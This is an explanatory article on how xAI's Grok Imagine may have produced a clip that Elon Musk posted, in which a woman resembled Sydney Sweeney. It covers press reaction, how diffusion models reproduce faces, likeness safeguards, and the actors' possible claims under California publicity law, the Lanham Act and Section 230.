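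The replies to Musk's post gave critics another reason to worry. PinkNews wrote that many users were delighted about making their own clips of Sweeney, and quoted one who predicted, "Gooners gonna have a field day with it." ("Gooners" is internet slang for people who spend hours masturbating to pornography.) Comic Sands reported that some people replied with their own videos, which it did not describe. One quoted reply can't show how common the attitude was, and Musk did not invite anyone to make sexual videos of Sweeney. But the clip showed a large audience that Grok Imagine could produce her face, and the prompt was public.

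### The case for the clip

According to First Curiosity, Musk's supporters said he was simply pushing technological and cultural boundaries. This is rather vague, and the details of the clip support a better defense. A user made it to show what the tool could do and published the prompt, which did not name Sweeney. Musk's caption made clear that the footage came from Grok, so he wasn't passing it off as real. The character says nothing false or humiliating about Sweeney, and the scene is not sexual apart from the glance at the end. A short joke about video length is also a small matter compared with Grok publicly stripping the clothes from women's photographs on the same network shortly before.

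A defender could add that AI-generated faces will often look like somebody. If every resemblance required permission, anyone who made a video would have to compare each invented character with countless real people. That would be an absurd burden for someone who had only asked for two people in a spaceship.

The argument works well for faint or accidental resemblances that nobody notices, but less well here, because the match was easy to see. Musk could have asked for a version with a different woman, and the same two lines would have advertised the update just as clearly. The missing name may excuse Patrascu for generating the face, but it does little to excuse Musk for using it once he could see whose it was.

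Patrascu's defense depends on how the clip was made. If someone supplied a picture of Sweeney with the prompt, they did ask for her likeness, and the strongest part of the defense fails. If not, much of the responsibility shifts to xAI, because its model produced a famous woman's face that no one had requested.

### Thin coverage and few answers

The coverage came mostly from entertainment and viral-news sites, though PinkNews was an exception. ComingSoon covers films and television, while We Got This Covered, Comic Sands and First Curiosity publish largely celebrity stories. General news organizations reported heavily on Grok that week, but usually on the sexualized images and the investigations.

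Akbar's story did not mention Sweeney, or that the video Musk had used to announce the update showed an actress's likeness. It quoted Musk's caption, explained the update, and included a section on Grok's controversies, which covered Malaysia's restrictions and a finding by AI Forensics of about 800 pornographic images and videos from the Grok Imagine app.

None of the five articles about the clip quotes a response from Sweeney, Page, their representatives or SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union. None quotes a reply to the criticism from xAI or Musk, or any explanation from Patrascu beyond the prompt. First Curiosity wrote, in an unclear sentence, that Sweeney "has not been represented", which probably means that nobody had spoken on her behalf. We Got This Covered instead included old interviews about her body, including one from 2023 in which she said her mother had talked her out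 of a breast reduction at 18.

The lack of quotations is only weak evidence that these people had nothing to say, since none of the articles mentions a request for comment. The outlets published quickly, and a statement could have come later. First Curiosity did report that X had not explained how Grok Imagine protects the likenesses of real people.

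## How a video model can show a famous face that nobody named

ComingSoon wrote that Patrascu's prompt raised questions about how Grok Imagine had generated a face so much like Sweeney's without her name. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes two ways protected material can enter a generated video. The model can reproduce something from its training data (memorization), or it can carry over what a supplied image or prompt contains. For the January clip, this means that either the model had learned Sweeney's face in training or someone supplied it in an image or prompt, unless the face belonged to no real person and viewers only thought they recognized it.

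### From noise to frames

The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) sorts video generators into three families: generative adversarial networks, diffusion models and autoregressive models. Diffusion is the dominant method for high-quality video. The articles about the January clip do not say which method Grok Imagine used. Autoregressive models build their output piece by piece, but like diffusion models they combine chance with patterns from their training data, so most of what follows about faces applies to both.

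To train a diffusion model, developers mix captioned pictures or videos with random noise in varying proportions, up to pure noise. They adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise from the mixture and the caption. A network that does this well contains a lot of information about what pictures with a given caption tend to look like.

Generation runs the process in reverse. A text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings. The program then generates a block of random noise, usually in a compressed form that covers all the frames of the clip. The network uses the encoded prompt to estimate the noise in the block, and the program removes part of that noise. These two steps typically repeat a few dozen times. Broad shapes appear first, such as two figures in a dark corridor, and details such as eyelids and hair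 come later. Finally, a decoder turns the compressed result into ordinary frames. Because the network processes the frames together, the woman's face stays more or less the same throughout the clip.

Most generators also amplify the effect of the prompt, a technique called guidance. In each round, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and the program uses

blank estimate + w × (prompt estimate − blank estimate).

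A weight w above 1 moves the picture further towards the features that distinguish pictures with that caption from pictures in general. A high weight makes the results fit the prompt better but vary less between runs, which favors typical faces over unusual ones.

A prompt for a woman in a spaceship doesn't specify her face, so the random noise determines which face the video shows, within limits set by the training data. If the training data contains thousands of different women who fit the prompt, no face is much more likely than the others, and most runs produce a face that belongs to nobody. If one woman appears far more often than the rest, her face becomes more likely. Adding her name to the prompt makes most runs produce her face, but a description such as "blonde actress in her twenties" can be enough to produce it in some runs.

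Most experiments on this question use still images, but He, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that findings about image models carry over to some video services, which first generate a still and then animate it. xAI's later 1.5 model works this way when given only text, though the January model may not have.

### A face common in the training data

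Perhaps Grok Imagine was especially likely to generate Sweeney's likeness. That would explain the clip only if a model can reproduce a real person's face from a prompt that names nobody.

Yarkoni and Livni (2025) showed in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real human model from a shopping site. Print-on-demand shops paste many designs onto the same few photographs, so one person can appear in the training data many times with a different print on the shirt. Yarkoni and Livni collected about 108 product phrases from old snapshots of such shops, combined them with six descriptions such as "Floral" and "Galaxy", and generated 25 to 50 images per prompt, mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022. They masked the part of each picture that changes, such as the shirt, and searched the rest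 for near-duplicates. They traced some of these to the original photographs by using Google Lens and searching the shops.

This is the closest experiment to the January clip because none of its prompts asked for a particular person, but it still isn't very close. The shops pair one phrase with one photograph many times over, whereas press photographs show Sweeney in many different poses, usually with her name in the caption. Phrases such as "live-action" and "handheld camera" have no special connection to her. When Yarkoni and Livni reused phrases that had worked on the old model, they also got some matches from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, but to a lesser extent.

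Fictional characters are a better comparison in one respect, because they appear in many poses in training data, as celebrities do. Luxi He and colleagues tested 50 of them and found that the words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. The image model Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them, and about 48% when it described them in about 60 words without the name. Five keywords worked almost as well as the description if they often appeared with the character's name in LAION, a huge public collection of web images and captions. Descriptions and keywords also worked on VideoFusion, a text-to-video model.

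But a description of Mario includes a red cap, a bushy mustache and blue overalls, and anyone who draws those things has more or less drawn Mario. No short list of features identifies an actress in the same way.

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, gave fourteen image models 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, logos and celebrities. The models produced something recognizable for about 50% of the prompts with names and 27% to 28% of those without. Celebrities had by far the lowest rate of the five categories, even though the models refused relatively few celebrity prompts. The researchers, most of them at Sony AI, suggest that some of their descriptions were too generic. Daniel Craig's description listed short, dark hair, piercing blue eyes and a strong jawline, features that many men share. The researchers add that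 some developers may have removed celebrities from their training data or altered famous faces in the output.

The figure for prompts without names is probably somewhat too high. Hoag and colleagues used another AI model to judge the pictures, and in a separate test that model was right only 67.7% of the time and tended to report celebrities, characters or logos that were not there. It also counted anyone recognizable, not just the person described. That makes the figure less useful for measuring how often a description of Craig produces Craig, but it suits the January clip fairly well, because the question there is whether a prompt can return a star the user never had in mind.

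Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated how often a person must appear in the training data before a model can imitate them. They used four older image models whose training data is public. For each of 400 celebrities, they counted the training images that actually showed the person, because only about 60% of images whose captions mentioned a person or art style contained that person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each celebrity and scored how closely the faces matched the real ones. The average score jumped once celebrities had a certain number of training images, which the researchers call the imitation threshold. It was between 371 and 626 images, depending on the model.

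Their chart for one of the models lists 687 training images of Sweeney and 178 of Regé-Jean Page, with a threshold of 399 and a margin of 85. A model trained on that data should imitate Sweeney fairly well and Page poorly. But the counts are old. According to Yarkoni and Livni, the last web crawl that went into LAION's largest collection dates from April 2021, a few months after *Bridgerton* made Page famous and before *The White Lotus* aired. xAI presumably trained Grok Imagine on newer data with far more pictures of both actors.

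Every prompt in this experiment included the celebrity's name, as in "High-resolution close-up image of X". The threshold is therefore the number of pictures a model needs before it can produce a person's face from their name. It is only indirect evidence about prompts without a name, which would presumably require more pictures. Verma and colleagues also calculated the threshold for celebrities as a group, so it may be wrong for any one of them.

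Research on memorization in video models mostly examines the copying of particular videos. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) noted that copying was prominent in diffusion models trained on collections of faces. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), researchers gave the video model ModelScope the captions that recurred most often in a large training set, and asked people to compare the results with the original videos. The researchers chose those captions because they were likely to trigger copying, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary prompts. *VidLeaks* (2026) reports that if a video was in the training data, repeated runs with the same prompt produced scenes that varied less. These findings support only the general possibility that a video model could reproduce a memorized face.

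### A prompt rewritten before generation

The model may not have received the prompt as Patrascu published it, because some services first have a chatbot expand a user's prompt. Luxi He and colleagues imitated this step with GPT-4 and the rewriting instructions of DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator. The word "Mario" became a description of a fictional middle-aged man of Italian descent with blue overalls, a bushy mustache and a red cap. Rewriting reduced the number of recognizable characters from about 30 of 50 to 14. When a character was still recognizable, the rewritten prompt tended to contain more of the keywords most closely associated with that character.

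Grok Imagine could have expanded "a woman" into a young, blonde, blue-eyed actress in the same way, which would have made a face like Sweeney's more likely. It could also have added her name, but that would be odd, since developers generally use rewriting to keep famous people out. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes tests of whether the system refused requests for public figures or modified them so that no public figure appeared. In an early trial, OpenAI also found that the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly white, young and female, and it changed the rewriting to ask for more variety. Sweeney fits that description, so a generator with the same bias would be more likely to produce a woman who roughly resembles her, though many other women fit it too.

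None of the articles about the clip says whether Grok Imagine rewrote the prompt. Unless the rewriting added Sweeney's name, it would not explain the likeness by itself. It could make the model more likely to produce her face, but the model must already have learned her face from its training data.

### A picture that already showed her

The simplest explanation would be that Patrascu gave the model a picture. He could have started from a photograph of Sweeney, or from a still he had generated in another AI program with a prompt that named her. The only direct evidence against this is First Curiosity's unexplained statement that the clip came from the text-to-video option.

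Only one outlet, We Got This Covered, identified the man in the clip as Page. If it was right, the clip shows two particular stars. A single supplied picture of both would explain this, and chance would be much less likely to produce the pair. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt gives Sweeney's face in 1% of runs and Page's in 1%, independently. Both would then appear together in one run out of 10,000, and fifty attempts would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing such a clip. The two faces may not be independent, since a request for a cinematic look could make actors in general more likely. Even so, a firm identification of Page would make a supplied picture easily the best explanation.

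The voice is a weaker clue. PinkNews reported that it didn't match Sweeney's, which could be because the face came from a picture, which contains no voice, or because the model learned her face from still photographs. The voice in Musk's November clip was also unlike hers, although he presumably wanted Sweeney in that one. Grok Imagine may have been poor at imitating her voice, however her face got into the video.

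### One result chosen from many

People who publish AI videos often make several versions and keep the best. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of the clips made from a prompt resemble a star. The chance that at least one of fifty clips will resemble a star is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 69 clips, the chance is slightly better than even. If only one clip in a thousand resembles a star, the chance with fifty clips is about 5%.

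Patrascu may have kept the version with Sweeney's face because it was the funniest or most polished, or because he recognized her. The articles do not report how many versions he made.

Musk then made a second selection, from many users' clips. According to TechSpot, xAI announced at the launch of Grok Imagine 1.0 that users had created about 1.245 billion videos in the past 30 days, though Musk saw only a tiny fraction of these. If a hundred people had posted demonstrations of the update, each with a 1% chance of resembling a star, the chance that at least one did would have been 63%. Given his earlier posts, Musk was probably more likely than most people to pick a clip with Sweeney in it.

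Choosing which clip to share can't create a likeness, but it means the model doesn't have to produce one often. Grok Imagine may have returned Sweeney's face only once in a few hundred runs, and people would have seen only the run that Patrascu and Musk chose for the January clip.

### A resemblance in an invented face

The face might also have been new, and viewers may have seen Sweeney in it. Viewers know many celebrities, so an invented face is much more likely to resemble at least one of them than to resemble any particular one. Suppose that an invented face has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing for any particular celebrity, and that viewers know 1,000 of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that the face resembles none of them is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance that it resembles at least one.

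The 9.5% is the chance of resembling some celebrity, while the chance of resembling Sweeney in particular is still 1 in 10,000. Real celebrities' faces are also not independent, since many young actresses look similar, and a generator that favors young, white women will produce faces that resemble some stars much more often than others.

Expectation probably helped viewers see Sweeney in the video. After the December post, many people would have thought of her when they saw a blonde woman in a video on Musk's account. Anyone who first saw the clip in an article had already read her name in the headline.

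Still, chance resemblance doesn't explain the woman very well. All five articles identified her as Sweeney, and none suggested anyone else. The writers may have copied the identification from one another or from users on X, but ComingSoon called the resemblance close, and a writer who disagreed could easily have said so. Chance resemblance is a better explanation for the man, because only one outlet recognized him, as one would expect if his face was invented and happened to look a bit like somebody.

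### Did xAI tune Grok towards Sweeney?

We Got This Covered suggested that Grok was copying Musk's interest in Sweeney, and some users suspected that Musk had altered Grok. Both assumed that the system favored her.

xAI could have arranged this without much difficulty. In a side experiment, Yarkoni and Livni further trained Stable Diffusion on 54 pictures, made by placing 18 patterns on three photographs of a coffee mug. The model then reproduced the photographs almost unchanged around new patterns. With more realistic pictures, it blended them instead of copying them. Traces of the backgrounds even appeared when the prompt was for a tea cup. A company with xAI's resources could certainly make a particular actress more likely to appear.

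But there is no evidence that xAI biased the model towards Sweeney. The argument that it did rests on the clip and on Musk's interest in her, and all the other explanations fit those facts equally well. If xAI had done this, she should have appeared in many other people's videos without being requested. With more than a billion videos generated a month, somebody would probably have noticed, and none of the articles reports such a pattern.

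Even if xAI had trained Grok Imagine on posts from X and included Musk's unintentionally, his handful of memes and jokes about Sweeney would have had little effect next to the many press photographs of her. Some of those posts did not show her face at all.

### Rerunning the prompt

The two most plausible explanations are that someone supplied a picture to the model, or that the model produced a common face and someone selected that output. The first fits better if the man is Page, and the second if he is nobody in particular. A fairly simple experiment could decide between them.

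Someone would run the published prompt many times without a picture, using the January version of Grok Imagine and fresh random noise each time. A face-recognition program would then convert every generated face into a list of numbers and compare it with photographs of Sweeney and Page. To show that a high score means something, the experimenter should also compare the faces with photographs of similar-looking actors, and run a few other prompts for women in spaceships. If a thousand runs produced no likeness at all, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3%. (The usual rule is that zero hits in n attempts puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at about 3/n.)

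The spread of the faces would be informative too. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, developed a way to separate memorized faces from invented ones without reference photographs. They took the names of 1,269 public figures and paired each with a made-up variant, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Four image models then generated four pictures for every name. When a model had memorized someone, the four faces were usually close together, and when it had invented a face, they tended to scatter. The researchers measured this as the average squared distance of the faces from their mean:

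δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²,

where k is the number of pictures, eᵢ is the list of numbers for one face and ē is the mean of those lists. They combined δ with a second measure, which shows whether a name's average face closely resembles that of some other name, as generic faces do. For the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, the two measures distinguished real names from made-up ones with 79% accuracy, and with 90% accuracy among the more famous half.

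These prompts also contained names, so the method would need adapting. A tight cluster near Sweeney's photographs would point to memorization, but one somewhere else might only be the model's default face, since some models produce much less variety than others. People should also check the matches, because the automatic scores correlated only moderately with human judgments in a test (0.56 overall and 0.47 for women).

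Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Likely result of the rerun |
|---|---|
| Common face in the training data | Sweeney's likeness in a noticeable share of runs, in a tight cluster |
| Rewritten prompt | Her likeness appears with rewriting switched on and becomes rarer or vanishes with it off |
| Supplied picture | Neither actor appears, or only very rarely |
| One result chosen from many | Her likeness in a small share of runs |
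| Resemblance in an invented face | Scattered faces that match Sweeney no better than they match similar actresses |
| Tuning towards Sweeney | Her likeness also appears for unrelated prompts |

Intermediate results could be hard to interpret. One likeness in 500 runs would fit both a lucky selection and a chance resemblance, so the experimenter would have to examine how close the match was. xAI has released newer models since January, and testing those would provide little evidence about the old one.

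It would be easier to ask Patrascu whether he uploaded a picture, or to ask xAI, which may have logs that show this and what text reached the model.

### Name filters and face checks

A name filter compares a prompt with a list of forbidden names. It could not have stopped the January clip, because the prompt contained no name. In the tests by Hoag and colleagues, the three strictest models refused about 80% of prompts with names, two to five times their rates for prompts without names. On average, all fourteen models refused only 7% to 8% of prompts without names.

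OpenAI got better results with DALL·E 3 by combining a list of public figures with prompt rewriting and a filter that checked finished images for public figures. The Decoder reported that in tests with 500 prompts, these measures reduced the generation of public figures to zero when the prompt named them and to 0.7% for indirect requests such as "a famous pop star".

A service can also steer the model away from a face during generation. A negative prompt lists what to keep out of the picture and typically replaces the blank prompt in the guidance formula, so that each round moves the picture away from the listed items. He and colleagues found that combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts cut the number of recognizable characters from about 30 of 50 to 4 in Playground v2.5, and from 28 to 11 in VideoFusion. Negative prompts also helped when the user had described a character without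 naming it. But the service has to guess which character to avoid. That is feasible when the prompt describes a video game plumber with a red cap, but a woman in a spaceship could end up resembling any of hundreds of actresses.

The remaining option is to check the finished video. A service would compare each face in it with a gallery of protected people and hold back the video if any face matched. Hoag and colleagues report that Google says it has safeguards for celebrities at both the prompt and output stages.

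Scale makes this check difficult. xAI's figure of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days is about 41.5 million a day. Suppose that each video contains one invented face, the gallery holds 1,000 people, and the program makes one false match in every 10,000 comparisons. The check would then wrongly flag 9.5% of all videos, or about 3.9 million a day. With one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly flag about 41,000 a day. That stricter setting would also miss more real likenesses, especially in profile, in poor light or with different hair.

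A false match need not do much harm, though. Someone who asked for a woman in a spaceship, with nobody particular in mind, would lose nothing if the service quietly discarded the clip and generated another with a different face. At the lower error rate, this would add about 0.1% to xAI's computing work. It is harder when a user uploads a photograph of someone who happens to look like a star. A new attempt would only produce the same face, so the service would have to block an innocent video, ask for proof of identity or let the video through.

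## Whether an actor can sue over such a clip

No report shows that Sweeney has sued Musk, xAI, X or Patrascu over the January clip, or that Page, the actor one outlet thought it recognized beside her, has sued. Sweeney may have complained privately, since lawyers usually begin with a letter. California generally allows two years for such claims, so she would have until late January 2028 to sue.

Sweeney would probably sue under California law, because she works in Hollywood and California courts have decided more disputes over actors' faces and voices than most. Musk lives in Texas, and his lawyers might argue for Texas law, which has no publicity statute for living people. In California, she could bring claims under the state's publicity statute and its older, judge-made right of publicity, along with a federal claim for false endorsement. On the known facts, she would have a respectable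 case against Musk and xAI, who used the clip to promote a product, and a weaker one against Patrascu and X.

### The statute and the older right

California's Civil Code section 3344 makes a person liable for knowingly using someone else's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without prior consent, on products or to advertise or sell goods or services. The plaintiff must also show an injury, and courts look for a direct connection between the use and the commercial purpose.

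The legislature enacted the statute in 1971 to complement an existing right. Using a person's name or image commercially without consent had long been an invasion of privacy under common law, according to the California Assembly's *SB 683*, an analysis of a recent amendment. In *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), which the legal research site Alexi quotes, a California appeals court set out both rights. The common-law claim requires that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent and to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that this caused an injury. "Identity" is broader than "likeness", and an honest mistake is generally no defense.

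The amendment, SB 683, took effect on 1 January 2026, four weeks before Musk's post. It lets a plaintiff ask for a court order early in the case, and a defendant ordered to take a likeness down normally has two business days to comply. The text in force doesn't mention "digital replicas", although Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) reported that the amendment also extended liability to them. According to CalMatters' *SB 683*, the bill incorporated changes from another bill, SB 11, that would operate only if both became law, which likely explains the mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 683 on 10 October 2025, but LegiScan's *CA SB11* records that he vetoed SB 11 three days later.

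California now protects dead performers more explicitly than living ones. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that the state revised its separate statute on deceased people in 2025 to address digital replicas. Sweeney would have to argue that a realistic AI picture of her is a "likeness" in the ordinary sense, which shouldn't be difficult.

### Recognizable without a name

For photographs, the statute requires that a viewer be able to tell with the naked eye that the person shown is the person complaining. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the same idea to a drawing. An artist had drawn a baseball pitcher for a beer advertisement from a newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe, but changed the number and left out the team name. The court let Newcombe's claim go ahead, largely because his pitching stance was distinctive.

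A year earlier, the same court had considered two animatronic figures in airport bars modeled on the television series *Cheers*. The actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger said the figures looked like them. The bar company answered that it had a license for the characters, but the court held in *Wendt v. Host International* that a jury should decide whether the figures resembled the actors themselves.

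For Sweeney, the January clip is an easier case than either of these because all five articles identified her, though her lawyers would still want evidence from ordinary viewers. Page would have more trouble than Sweeney.

Two older cases go further and protect people whom an advertisement doesn't name or show. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of Midler's former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit rejected Midler's claim under section 3344, because the voice on the recording was the backup singer's and "likeness" meant a visual image. But it allowed her common-law claim, holding that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

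In *White v. Samsung Electronics America* (1992), Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued over an advertisement for Samsung video recorders. The advertisement, set in the future, showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewelry beside the show's letter board. White had not agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that Samsung might still have appropriated her identity, because viewers could tell that the advertisement referred to her. Juries later awarded Midler and White about $400,000 each.

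*Midler* gives Sweeney little direct help, because the character in the clip apparently doesn't sound like her. *White* would matter more if xAI argued that the generated face was only similar to hers. In that case, the wig and the letter board identified White, and Musk's earlier posts about Sweeney might similarly help identify her.

Many lawyers think *White* went too far. When the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in dissent that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them. This objection has some force when the likeness is a robot in a wig, but much less when it is a realistic video of an actress's face.

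### An advertisement nobody paid for

A court would probably treat Musk's post as advertising, although it looked like many others on his account and there is no sign that anyone paid for it. A likeness can be used for "purposes of advertising" without paid placement. Musk ran the company that made the product, and both his caption and the woman on screen promoted its new features on the day it went on sale to developers.

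Musk could reply that he was sharing news, since the statute exempts uses connected with news and public affairs. The length of Grok's videos was arguably news to people who follow AI. But Sweeney had no part in that news, and a company's announcement of its own product doesn't become journalism when it is posted on a social network.

Consent is a simple issue because nobody has claimed to have it, but damages would be harder to work out. A successful plaintiff in California gets $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits attributable to the use. To establish those profits, she only has to prove the gross revenue, and the defendant then has to prove the costs. The court may also award punitive damages.

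Sweeney's actual damages would probably include the fee she could have charged for such a post. She would have difficulty showing how much of xAI's revenue came from a ten-second clip of her likeness, because developers had many other reasons to buy access. The statute also awards legal fees to the winner, so she might have to pay Musk's if she lost.

### Who used her face, and who knew

| Party | Use | Knowledge | Gain |
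|---|---|---|---|
| Patrascu | Made and posted the clip | Certain if he supplied her name or picture, otherwise depends on whether he recognized her | Attention for his work, with no reported payment |
| Musk | Shared it to announce an update | Very probable | Promotion of a company he controlled |
| xAI | Generated the clip and benefited from Musk's promotion | Probably through Musk | Publicity for a product on sale |
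| X | Displayed both posts | Arguable, again through Musk | Traffic |

Musk's use of Sweeney's likeness could be "knowing" even though the published prompt didn't name her. Section 3344 covers using a likeness to advertise, which happens after the video is generated. Musk could see the woman's face by the time he posted the clip, so he knowingly used Sweeney's likeness if he recognized her. His earlier posts about her make it very likely that he did.

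Musk's lawyers would have to argue that he didn't notice the resemblance, or that he noticed it but thought the face was invented. Sweeney's lawyers could ask for his messages about the clip and point out that the post stayed up after articles had identified her. Musk might say instead that he assumed Patrascu had permission. That would be more plausible for an advertiser who had bought a finished photograph from an agency than for someone sharing a user's demonstration.

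Patrascu knew whose face he was using if he uploaded Sweeney's picture or typed her name at an earlier stage. Otherwise, he knew only if he recognized her in the result. He published the clip to show what he could do with Grok Imagine, and it's less clear that this counts as advertising. The common-law claim might fit his case better, because it doesn't require knowledge and covers advantages other than money.

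xAI appears in two roles. As an advertiser, it would probably share Musk's liability, since he was promoting its product as its chief. As the maker of the generator, it produced the face, and a lawyer might argue that it had used Sweeney's likeness "in" a product. This second theory is untested and hard to reconcile with the requirement of knowledge. Nobody at xAI was watching when Patrascu's video finished.

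X mainly displayed other people's posts. In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), a California appeals court rejected a rapper's publicity claim over pages that users had made about him, holding that Facebook did not use his identity merely by selling advertisements next to those pages. The statute also exempts the owners and employees of an advertising medium unless they knew of the unauthorized use. X might have more trouble meeting that condition than newspapers and television stations usually do, because Musk, who controlled X, had posted the clip himself.

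A plaintiff can sue Musk personally over an AI-made promotional picture. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a federal judge refused to dismiss a copyright suit against him and Tesla over an image shown at a Tesla event in 2024. The producer Alcon alleges that the defendants used an image generator to make the picture from a still of *Blade Runner 2049*, after Alcon refused them permission to use the film and left them only about five hours to change their plans for the event. The defendants argue that the two pictures are too different for infringement and that theirs was fair use. The judge held that copying the still into the generator might itself be an infringement, regardless of how similar the result was.

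If Patrascu had started from a press photograph of Sweeney, the photographer might also have a copyright claim, whether or not Sweeney sued. If Patrascu used only text, there would be no such copyright claim, but Sweeney's own claim would be much the same.

### Would viewers think she had approved?

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, forbids commercial uses that are likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsors or approves of a product. Celebrities can sue under it for false endorsement because their names and faces work rather like trademarks. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a New York court stopped a video rental chain from using a Woody Allen lookalike in its advertisements.

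This is probably Sweeney's weakest claim, because she would have to prove likely confusion, though not that Musk knew anything. The caption began "Grok video", so few people can have thought she had acted in the scene. According to PinkNews, users replied with plans for their own clips of her, which suggests they understood how this one was made.

A viewer who knows that a video is artificial may still not know whether the actress approved it. Some celebrities license their voices and faces to AI companies, and Sweeney was well known for advertising jeans, so a viewer could reasonably have assumed that xAI had paid her.

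Lawyers usually test this with a survey. They might show the January clip to one group and the same scene with an unfamiliar woman's face to another, then ask both whether anyone in the video had approved the product. If 25% of the first group and 10% of the second said yes, the 15-point difference would be the confusion caused by Sweeney's face. Judges have often accepted figures of about that size as support for a claim and treated figures below 10% as evidence against it.

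Courts in the Ninth Circuit also weigh how well known the plaintiff is to the product's customers, how closely her fame relates to the product, how similar the likeness is and what the defendant intended. Most of these factors would help Sweeney. She is a film actress, the product makes film-like scenes, and anyone can try it without much thought. But a judge could still decide that the caption made confusion unlikely.

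### Free expression and transformative use

Musk and Patrascu would certainly argue that the clip is a joke and that the First Amendment protects it. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), a case about T-shirts with a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, California's Supreme Court held that an artist has this defense if the work uses a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something new, rather than mainly reproducing it. The artist lost because the court found that his drawing, though skillful, was still just a picture of the Stooges.

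In 2003, DC Comics won with a transformative-use defense after it turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains. In 2011, the band No Doubt defeated the same defense after Activision put realistic versions of its members into a video game. A California appeals court reasoned that the avatars were still doing what had made the band famous, even when they appeared in fanciful settings and sang other people's songs.

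The January clip is closer to No Doubt's avatars. It shows a realistic Sweeney doing her job, acting in what looks like a film. The conversation about video length is new, but it has nothing to do with her, and the joke would work with any actress. A video that mocked Sweeney's jeans campaign would have a better defense because it would be commenting on her.

Before comparing any of this, a court would have to decide whether the post was commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection. Dustin Hoffman lost on this point in 2001, when the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge's $3 million award against *Los Angeles Magazine*. The magazine had digitally altered a still from *Tootsie* to show him in a current designer's gown and high heels. The court held that the picture was part of an editorial feature on fashion in famous films, even though the magazine named the designers and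 hoped to sell copies. Musk would find it hard to present a two-clause product announcement as an editorial feature. In *White*, Samsung defended its robot as a parody, but the court said the ad's main message was to buy Samsung's recorders.

The defense would be stronger for a deepfake that didn't promote anything. *Deepfake Developers Appropriate Celebrity Likenesses* describes a video in which AI versions of 20 Jewish celebrities wore shirts attacking Kanye West, who had been selling shirts with swastikas. Scarlett Johansson, one of the 20, denounced the video. She had as little say as Sweeney did, but the developers were commenting on a public controversy, so a court would be much more reluctant to hold them liable. The article warns that US publicity laws don't explicitly cover AI copies of celebrities. That is mostly true, but the word "likeness" in existing laws probably covers an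 AI copy used in an advertisement.

### Section 230

X would also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over what its users write. As a user of X, Musk could try the same defense. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article.

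Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property, and courts disagree about whether that includes publicity rights. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property, partly because websites would otherwise face dozens of different state laws. That reading means Section 230 blocks state-law publicity claims. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, had found a security-camera photograph of herself in online dating advertisements, and a majority of the court held that her state-law publicity claim fell within the exception.

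Sweeney's choice of court could therefore decide whether she had a state claim against X. Her false-endorsement claim should survive in either court because federal trademark law falls within the exception, but confusion is hardest to prove for that claim.

In California, Section 230 might protect Musk from the state claims if he only passed on Patrascu's video, even though he saw whose face it was. Sweeney's lawyers would answer that the wrong was using her face to advertise, and that Musk did much of that himself by adding his caption. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), defendants lose this protection if they materially contribute to what makes the content unlawful. Her lawyers could add that Musk was speaking for the company whose software had created the video, so the content did not really come from someone else.

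It is doubtful that Section 230 covers an AI company's own output. The law counts anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as a provider of that information, and a video generator creates nearly everything in the finished video. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text would fall outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling. Companies can argue that users choose the content with their prompts and that a generator is a neutral tool, like a word processor.

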